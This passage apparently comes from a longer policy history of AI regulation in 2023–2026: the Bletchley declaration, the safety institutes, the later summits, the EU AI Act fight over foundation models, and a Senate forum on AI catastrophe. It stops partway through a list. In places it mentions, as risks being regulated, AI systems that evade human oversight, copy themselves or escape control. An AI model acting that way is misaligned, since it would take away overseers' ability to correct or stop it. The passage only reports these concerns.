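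Martin's history supports Harris's priorities, but his view that the risks are separate counts against her definition. In practice the definition may not have mattered much. Biden had already used different tools for different risks, such as reports on the largest models and appeals to a human over federal agencies' decisions. Some tools, such as incident reporting, also serve both ends of the spectrum. British officials pointed out in their discussion paper that bias in a model is itself a kind of alignment problem, because the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The main difficulty arises when one organisation with limited staff has to cover the whole spectrum, as Harris was about to ask of the new American institute.

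*US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023), a Reuters report in The Star, quotes a source in Britain's technology department who did not mind the American "policy blitz" but would "obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

Many people who shared Harris's concerns were not at Bletchley. Most of the civil society organisations in London met at the British Library because they had not been invited to the summit, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Some saw the summit's narrow focus as a sign that powerful companies had taken over the subject of AI safety.

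### The Bletchley Declaration

That same day, 28 countries and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and six EU member states, among them France, Germany and Italy. New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is just over two pages long.

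The signatories defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models", including foundation models, that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included some narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for designing biological agents.

This frontier moves as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 would have dropped behind it by 2025 without becoming any safer, and its weights might by then have been freely available. The definition also lacks a threshold, like the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, that a developer could have used to work out whether a given model was covered. Neither problem mattered much in a text that placed no duties on developers, but the definition would be a poor starting point for rules that did.

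In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments wrote that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the declaration's best-known sentence, they wrote that the most powerful abilities of such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

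The Bletchley Declaration did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and its phrase "issues of control" is a mild description of machines that nobody can stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, complained in *On the UK Summit* that the declaration neglected existential risk, but said he would have been thrilled with this much progress six months earlier. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, was more positive and welcomed an international consensus that future systems could cause catastrophic harm if developers did not make safety a priority. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Safety* (2023), saw "no credible existential threat from AI" and wanted a ban on regulating large models.

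The governments set a two-part agenda. They would identify the risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them, and each would develop policies suited to those risks, including more openness from developers, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

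All of this was voluntary. The governments said that developers of unusually powerful AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They set no deadline or penalty and did not promise to pass any law. Mowshowitz thought they had at least outlined two regimes, in which each country would set its own policy on ordinary AI and all would cooperate on frontier AI. That is a generous reading, because the governments wrote that even their approaches to frontier risks might differ according to national circumstances and laws.

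Scientists from China and the West had just gone further in a joint statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and others wrote that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits, and red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

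According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, which would amount to licensing. There were also suggestions that governments should test models early in training as well as before release. Participants also discussed an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, and they agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France. CSIS reports that delegates considered existing systems fairly easy to control and not an existential risk.

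The declaration achieved little as regulation but more as diplomacy, chiefly because China signed it. Nine signatories, including China, Kenya, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, so those older, Western-led forums could not have produced the same text. Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Martin agreed, and added that excluding China would have done nothing to slow its AI development. Signing a text that included the word "catastrophic" didn't commit China to anything, but it meant that later negotiators would not have to start by arguing about whether the danger exists.

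### What the European Commission wanted

At Bletchley on 2 November, von der Leyen presented a more demanding plan than she had in September. Her speech, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* (von der Leyen, 2023), proposed four pillars: independent scientists with public money and access to supercomputers; international standards for testing; reporting and follow-up of every significant incident; and a system of alerts from "trusted flaggers". She modelled the incident reporting on aviation, where airlines and regulators investigate errors and publish the results, and the alerts on cybersecurity.

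Sunak thought AI was too poorly understood to legislate for. Von der Leyen had similar doubts but drew the opposite conclusion. She told the summit that complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested", so developers had to act quickly when problems appeared, both before and after a model went on sale. She said companies should bear more responsibility as their models became more capable, but public authorities were ultimately responsible for people's safety and therefore needed binding rules and powers to intervene, as a "backstop to self regulation".

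The Commission president has the stronger argument on powers. If tests will always miss some problems, someone must be able to act when those problems appear, and a government that waits until it fully understands the technology may wait indefinitely. Sunak could fairly have replied that officials without expertise would use legal powers badly.

The main weakness of her September speech was that it offered very little on the most capable models. At Bletchley she addressed this by describing a European AI Office that could oversee those models, help develop tests for them and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She said the office, which EU negotiators were still discussing, should cooperate with the new British and American institutes. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, called Bletchley the "most symbolic" place to discuss AI safety, because of the Enigma code.

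### The agreement on testing

On 2 November a smaller group made a separate arrangement, meeting the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss testing their next models. The group consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. China, India and Brazil did not take part, nor did any African country. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

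The governments recognised "their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries. The tests should take place before and after release and cover national security, public safety and serious harm to society. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. Sharing results mattered most to countries without frontier developers, which would otherwise have had to trust the company or the US government.

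British officials made the testing arrangement sound firmer than it was. In the chair's summary, they wrote that participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A UK government press release described a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models are safe. In the joint statement, governments used only the verbs "plan" and "recognise", subject to their circumstances and laws. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but nobody wrote down how long the testers would have, which results would count as a failure, or what would happen to a model that failed.

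Before the summit, the British government drew up a list of 42 safety practices and asked the main developers how they would follow them. Seven developers published their policies on 27 October. Mowshowitz considered this one of the strongest results of the exercise because outsiders could now compare the companies and press the laggards to do better.

### Two institutes and their new names

Sunak's institute took over the work of his taskforce. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the science department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. He reported that by the end of October his research team had 150 years of combined experience. He admitted that the government could not match the companies' pay and had to attract recruits with the mission instead. The institute's first goal was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

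Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in her London speech, and the administration placed it inside NIST. Its tasks, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), included evaluating dangerous capabilities and writing technical guidance on watermarks, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. Neither the American institute nor its British counterpart had the power to demand access to a model or delay its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

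Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government, by then under Labour, renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Under voluntary agreements, the centre still tests whether models can help people with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses Chinese and other foreign systems, and is supposed to defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

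Within two years, both governments had removed from their institutes' work much of what Harris had said "AI safety" should include. The institutes kept mostly the catastrophic risks she had described, now labelled as security.

British officials also became more willing to warn about loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, included AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update in October 2025, though he called this a potential future risk and warned against hype. In a later set of scenarios, government analysts wrote that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", as reported in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Annex A had said only that nobody could rule out such a threat.

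### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders' declaration had the same backers as the testing arrangement at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU. A broader group of 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, but China, which attended, did not. The signatories agreed to work out when a model's risks would become severe. Their examples included a model evading human oversight or helping someone acquire biological or chemical weapons.

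In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, went further than the governments. They promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was close to the "gates" that participants had discussed at Bletchley, except that each company would set its own limits and decide whether its model stayed within them.

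The hosts of the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, dropped safety from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. The EU and about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China had also signed at Bletchley, but not in Seoul. The United States and Britain, which had both founded safety institutes during the Bletchley summit, declined to sign in Paris. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and criticised European regulation. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

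India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States signed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration was mostly about spreading AI's economic benefits, and its projects were voluntary, so signing it committed the United States to very little.

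## The European Union's dispute over foundation models and the December agreement

In early November 2023 the AI Act was nearly finished, and its rules on foundation models seemed close to settled. At a meeting on 10 November, eight days after the Bletchley summit ended, France and Germany asked the other negotiators to drop those rules. The European Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, later told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on that day he would have put the chance of a deal at "maybe 0% or 10%".

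The tight schedule put the whole law at risk. Negotiators had planned their last meeting for 6 December, Belgium would take over the Council presidency from Spain in January, and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June. If the talks ran past February, the law might be delayed until 2025.

### Parliament's rules for every foundation model

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use, so governments spent two years working out how to treat a model with thousands of uses. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces their attempts. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wanted to leave general-purpose AI alone until somebody sold it for a use the Act covered. France took over in 2022 and proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might be built into high-risk products. The Czech presidency then wanted those systems to meet every high-risk requirement. Eighteen months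 after its proposal, France was leading the opposition to duties for general-purpose AI.

Parliament went further than any of them. On 14 June 2023 its members voted by 499 to 28 for a long list of amendments. One of them, Article 28b, put the term "foundation model" into the text for the first time. It placed duties on the developer of every such model, whatever people used it for. The developer would have to:

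- identify and reduce the dangers it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law;
- check the training data for unsuitable sources and bias;
- test the model throughout its life for safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct it;
- give companies that build on the model the documents they need to comply with the law themselves;
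- register the model in a public EU database, with its abilities, limits and benchmark results, the computing power used, and the reasons for leaving any risk unreduced.

Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The corrigibility requirement was directly relevant to loss of control, though Parliament did not specify a test for it. Heise's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* reports that Parliament did not classify generative AI as high-risk from the outset, a classification OpenAI had lobbied against.

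The main weakness of Article 28b was that it would have imposed the same duties for a small company's modest model as for the successor to GPT-4. In *Open Letter EU AI Act* that month, more than 150 executives asked legislators to revise the text so that Europe would be competitive and part of the "technological avant-garde".

### Spain's tiers

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and tried to put most of the burden on the most capable models. On 17 October it circulated a plan, which the European AI Forum described a week later in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Under the plan, every developer would have to document its model, red-team it internally and run standard benchmarks. Developers of "very capable" models, which regulators would identify by training compute, would also have to let outside red-teamers vetted by the authorities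 test them. Further rules would cover general-purpose systems with very many registered users.

Parliament gave up its uniform rules, and on 24 October it and the Council seemed near a deal on tiers. Under the draft that Spain presented on 5 November, developers of the most powerful models would assess systemic risks, register their models and undergo audits. Two days later Spain proposed letting the Commission alone investigate compliance with some of these duties and enforce them, with the power to demand access to a model while doing so, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The two sides still disagreed about who should define the top tier. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament thought a decision this important belonged in the law itself.

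The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, rejected the compute threshold. Three start-ups, including Germany's Aleph Alpha, joined its statement. They argued that the amount of computing used in training does not indicate risk, and that the threshold would need constant updating and be easy to evade. Critics of President Biden's order made similar complaints. The same reply applies here, since regulators need compute only to choose which models to examine.

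The companies suggested sorting models by openness instead. All developers would document and red-team their models. Those that published the model and its documentation would have no further obligations, while closed models would face vetted outside testers before release and independent audits afterwards. This makes some sense for bias and ordinary security flaws, which outsiders can find more easily in an open model. But it would apply the lighter rules to open models, which pose a greater risk of catastrophic misuse because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

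Even so, Aleph Alpha had now publicly endorsed binding rules for at least some models. That month its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told a panel that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all".

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

Over the weekend of 18 November, Italy, France and Germany, the EU's three largest economies, sent the Commission and Parliament a joint *non-paper*, an informal position paper, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They thought the inherent risks lay in the systems people build with a model and how those systems are used. They would accept rules on general-purpose AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the underlying models and also opposed a two-tier approach.

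Instead of these rules, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on the principles the G7 had just agreed. The only mandatory part was the *model card*, a short public document describing a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Timnit Gebru, had proposed model cards in 2018, and many developers already published them. The non-paper's examples of what to include were the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limitations, the results of studies on bias, and security red-teaming.

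A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public where transparency required it. The governments wrote that "no sanctions would be applied initially." If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not fix the problem during an observation period, the EU could set up a sanctions system after an analysis and an impact assessment.

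Very little of this was mandatory in the ordinary sense. The cards would have followed best practice among developers, so the companies would largely have written their own standard. A developer that disclosed a serious danger on its card would have met its one firm obligation, and the card alone would not have required it to fix the problem. The cards would have given customers some information, and publicity can embarrass a company into behaving better. But the EU would probably have taken years to issue its first fine after a company first broke a promise.

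### The case for regulating uses

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral AI, argued for the governments' position. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2023). He noted that criminals use the programming language C to write malware, and that legislators ban the malware rather than the language. He saw a language model as a more abstract tool of the same kind, and saw nothing in its behaviour that called for different rules.

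Mensch's comparison of AI models to the programming language C works for many harms. A model that writes good prose can write a fraudulent letter, and fraud is already illegal. The comparison works much less well for weapons, because someone who wants to make a pathogen learns nothing about biology from C. Dario Amodei had told the US Senate in July that AI models could already supply some of the knowledge needed, though unreliably. Mensch was roughly right about the models available in 2023, but legislators were writing rules for those of 2026 and later.

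Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected on practical grounds that a developer cannot foresee everything other companies will build on its model, so it cannot fully prevent the harm those products do. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) added that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".

The politicians mostly talked about competition. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, had said at Bletchley that "before regulating, we must innovate". Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reports that Emmanuel Macron wanted the law to "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves". Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, made much the same argument and spoke of playing "in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*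 (2023). Robert Habeck, the economy minister, worried that Europe would end up with the best regulation but no companies of its own.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Both governments had particular companies in mind. Habeck had cited Aleph Alpha as the sort of firm that might struggle to comply with the law, and he attended the press conference where it announced $500 million in funding. The state of Baden-Württemberg already used the company's technology, and Wissing hoped to bring it into the federal administration. SAP and Bosch backed Aleph Alpha, according to Fortune (2023).

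Mistral's connections were even closer. Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, now advised the company and owned part of it. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, he helped organise the executives' letter in June, warned in October that the Act could "kill" Mistral, and sat with Mensch on a committee advising the French government on generative AI.

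This is a reason to check the claim that the rules would ruin these companies, though it doesn't make the governments' argument wrong. The only model Mistral had released by November 2023 had about 7 billion parameters. The EU eventually set the threshold for its stricter rules at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Mistral would have had to train that model on about 240 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, compared with the 2 trillion Meta had used for Llama 2.

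A two-tier law would therefore have spared Mistral the heavy duties and put them on its American rivals. Mistral presumably opposed tiers because it hoped to build models large enough for the top one. Mensch told TIME that regulating applications was the only way for Europe to avoid "US regulatory capture", but American companies would have had little reason to push for a law whose strictest rules fell mainly on them. His worry makes more sense for rules like Parliament's, which covered everybody.

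### Parliament's reply

Voss said Parliament could not accept the three governments' plan. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, had already called the Council's apparent direction "an absolute no go" because the Council seemed to want almost no rules for smaller models and perhaps some transparency for bigger ones. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, was more diplomatic, telling IAPP that there were "strong forces at play" and that he wanted neither too much regulation of foundation models nor too little.

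France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the law with the support of one more country. It needed the backing of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and these three have about 47%. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted on 21 November that binding rules on foundation models would not get the required majority in the Council.

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the idea of model cards, but kept a top tier for models posing a systemic risk, which regulators would at first identify by compute. Accounts differ on what that tier required. Taylor Wessing describes additional monitoring duties and says the proposal did not mention sanctions. TIME reported that the most powerful models would face only a non-binding code beyond the basic rules, and called this a setback for Parliament.

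*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) reports that experts also wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure". According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the scientists who had objected in an open letter to rules that covered only applications. Bengio said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". The Dutch government agreed that the models could carry risks of their own, and wanted proportionate duties for their developers.

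The public apparently agreed with Parliament rather than the three governments. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, commissioned a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies (2023) reports in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. More than 80% wanted the companies that create models, rather than the businesses that use them, to be liable for damage. Few respondents can have had firm views on foundation models before the poll.

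### Who can fix a faulty model?

The critics' best argument concerned downstream companies. Suppose a firm with ten employees builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4. The firm can write instructions for the model, filter its answers and test the tool on sample applications, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, because it only sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back. If the model is biased against a group of applicants, the firm may hide the bias in the cases it thinks to test, but only OpenAI can correct the model. Every other firm that uses the model inherits the same bias.

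Under the non-paper, the ten-person firm would still be legally responsible because recruitment is a high-risk use. Bareis concluded that the proposal moved compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of businesses and public agencies. The usual remedy is a contract in which the supplier accepts some of the risk, but Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on foundation models, pointed out that developers often have the bargaining power to shape these contracts.

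In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business group, welcomed lighter treatment for start-ups that develop models. But it wanted rules for the large, dominant developers, because they would otherwise push compliance onto their customers. This weakened the governments' claim to speak for European innovators, since Europe has many more companies that build on models than companies that train them.

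Bitkom is also right that developers can't foresee every use. Together, the two arguments favour having developers test and document the model while their customers take care of the particular use. Catastrophic risk strengthens the case for rules on the model itself, because a law that regulates only declared uses has no good way to deal with misuse or theft. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot that nobody sold for that purpose, and a thief who steals the weights isn't using anybody's product.

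Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise on 1 December. Every commercial developer would publish a transparency report, and high-impact models would also face red-teaming, outside audits and incident reporting. Its researchers assessed each disclosure and judged that most would have minimal cost, because developers already collect the information. They expected descriptions of training data to cost more, since publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits.

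They wanted the top tier to depend on a model's impact on society, measured for example by its number of users. This criterion suits widespread harms such as bias, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe because a new model has no users until its developer releases it. The compute used to train the model is known before release.

### The 37-hour negotiation

The last round of talks began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators stopped to sleep. By then they had settled the dispute over foundation models. They met again at 9am on Friday, spent the day mainly on police and security uses of AI, and reached a deal shortly before midnight.

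Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that Parliament's approach had mostly prevailed on foundation models. The agreement included the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but companies would use them to meet binding duties, rather than in place of those duties. The Council did better on Friday, when it won exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public places to look for victims, prevent terrorist attacks and find people suspected of listed crimes.

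For all general-purpose models, the negotiators agreed that developers must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of their training content. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists further duties for models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Their developers must:

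- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess systemic risks and reduce them;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity;
- report on its energy efficiency.

Until the EU had formal technical standards, developers could follow a code of practice to show that they complied. Open-source models would be exempt unless they posed a systemic risk or were part of a high-risk system.

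The new AI Office, inside the Commission, would supervise these models and enforce the rules. A panel of independent scientists would help classify and test models and would warn the office about systemic risks, much as von der Leyen had proposed at Bletchley. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the negotiators also agreed on maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned uses, €15 million or 3% for breaking other obligations, and €7.5 million or 1.5% for supplying incorrect information, whichever was higher in each case. Small companies would have lower caps.

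Ursula von der Leyen called the agreement "a historic moment" and said the Act "transposes European values to a new era". Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator for Parliament, praised its "resilience" and said the law would keep rights and freedoms at the centre of AI's development. Tudorache described the rules for large models as "ensuring they do not present systemic risks to the Union". That overstated the agreement, which required developers to assess and reduce such risks, because nobody could promise to eliminate them.

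Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, called it a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), he also complained that "a number of companies, backed by non-EU countries, tried to discourage us". He did not mention that the most serious threat to the law had come from three EU governments, including that of his own country, France.

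The Commission also said the AI Office would be the first body anywhere to enforce binding rules on AI. China had been applying binding rules to public generative AI services since August 2023, so the claim is true only if it refers to a law covering AI in general.

### From the announcement to the final text

The negotiators agreed on the main points in December but not on a complete text. White & Case's *Dawn of the EU's AI Act* (2023) warned clients that many details were still unknown. Parliament said only that the stricter duties would apply to models that "meet certain criteria", and neither the Commission nor Breton gave a number.

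Agence Europe did report the number, 10²⁵, but described it as a measure of computing speed. This is an easy mistake to make, because engineers write FLOPS for operations *per second*. The EU's threshold is the total number of operations used to train a model. The smallest cluster that Biden's order required companies to report, working at 40% of capacity, would reach that total in just under three days.

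Ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the compromise text on 2 February 2024, and the Council added the text to its announcement, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). Under the final law, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of the American one and probably low enough to cover GPT-4 and its successors.

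A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. It can change the threshold as technology improves without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can object. These provisions answer much of the complaint that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, but they work only if the AI Office notices that a smaller model has become dangerous.

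The final text also covers catastrophic risks in more detail than the December announcements did. One of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret a law) lists risks identified in international discussions. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, so a non-binding warning that governments made in November helped define a legal duty in the EU.

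The final law lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can also require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But developers do not need permission to release a new model, so the Act does not create the kind of licensing system American senators had proposed.

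### Macron's objection

Three days after the deal, Macron said at an innovation event in Toulouse that strict AI regulation was "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He thought Europe was choosing to regulate faster and harder than its main competitors, and would end up with rules for things it no longer invented or produced. The Slovenian site Računalniške novice reports that he praised Mistral, then eight months old and worth about €2 billion, as an example of "French genius".

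Macron had reason to worry about the law as a whole, which puts real costs on companies that sell AI for recruitment or medicine, but much less reason to complain about its rules for models. Mistral was far below the threshold for systemic risk, so the rules that applied to it were mostly paperwork, though the required summaries of training data might have led to copyright suits. France did not vote against the text in February.

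Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. The sum was small for either company, but the deal embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the large American companies.

### The rules in practice

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August. The bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

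The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it in consultation with about a thousand participants, and Bengio chaired the group working on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Under that chapter, developers must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

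Developers who sign the safety chapter promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. They send the AI Office a report on each new model and must generally let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. Companies made similar promises in Seoul in 2024, but now a regulator reads the reports. Each company still sets its own limits, and a regulator with few technical staff may find it hard to dispute them.

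Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission also clarified that a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. This protects the small downstream firms that Parliament worried about in 2023, but much less fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and whoever does it will usually be below the threshold.

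For the first year the Commission could not fine a developer that broke the model rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, in serious cases, order a developer to take a model off the market.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would, among other things, postpone the law's rules for high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal they could start as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

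Germany again wanted more, with its digital ministry pushing for a one-year delay to the EU AI Act, lighter duties for small companies and an end to the fundamental rights impact assessment, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. Parliament's negotiators had fought for that assessment in December 2023.

In March 2026 a group of organisations objected to another idea in the omnibus talks, which was to move high-risk products to a part of the Act where the Act's requirements apply only through separate laws for each industry. They argued in an open letter in German, *Offener Brief* (2026), that this would fragment the rules and cost companies more in the long run. The Commission's proposal had not changed the duties on general-purpose models or the dates on which they apply.

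## The Senate forum on AI catastrophe of 6 December 2023

On 6 December 2023, the day EU negotiators began their last round of talks on the AI Act, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer asked 17 guests at a Senate forum how likely AI was to end in disaster. Each had half a minute to give a "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for that probability, and a matching "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a p(doom) in double digits. Several others said zero. Stuart Russell rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended on what people decided to do.

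### Nine closed meetings

This was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, private meetings held from September to December. Schumer, a New York Democrat, hosted them with Martin Heinrich, also a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. When he announced the forums in June, Schumer said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. The four hosts later explained that AI does not fall neatly to any one committee. Witnesses at a hearing also mostly answer senators, and the hosts said they wanted experts to challenge one another candidly.

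The first forum took place on 13 September, the day of Ursula von der Leyen's speech in Strasbourg. According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), 22 guests attended, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the civil rights leader Maya Wiley, and more than 65 senators came to listen. Schumer asked the guests whether the government should play a part in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. They disagreed about how it should do so, with some wanting a new agency and others preferring to use existing bodies such as NIST.

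The senators could not ask questions, and the hosts kept the press out. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. About 60% of the first forum's guests came from high-profile technology companies, so she had reason to worry about who was shaping the senators' views. Later guest lists were more varied, and the hosts published written statements. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of the 17 guests at the December meeting. These changes partly answer Warren's objection, although outsiders still have to rely on the guests' accounts of the discussion. By then most senators had lost interest, and only two besides the hosts attended any part of the forum on catastrophe.

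### Bourgon's argument for expecting to lose control

Bourgon's statement was the most pessimistic. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Developers will probably soon build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. It will not stop at the human level, just as chess programs did not.
2. Nobody understands how these systems work, because developers grow them through training instead of designing them piece by piece.
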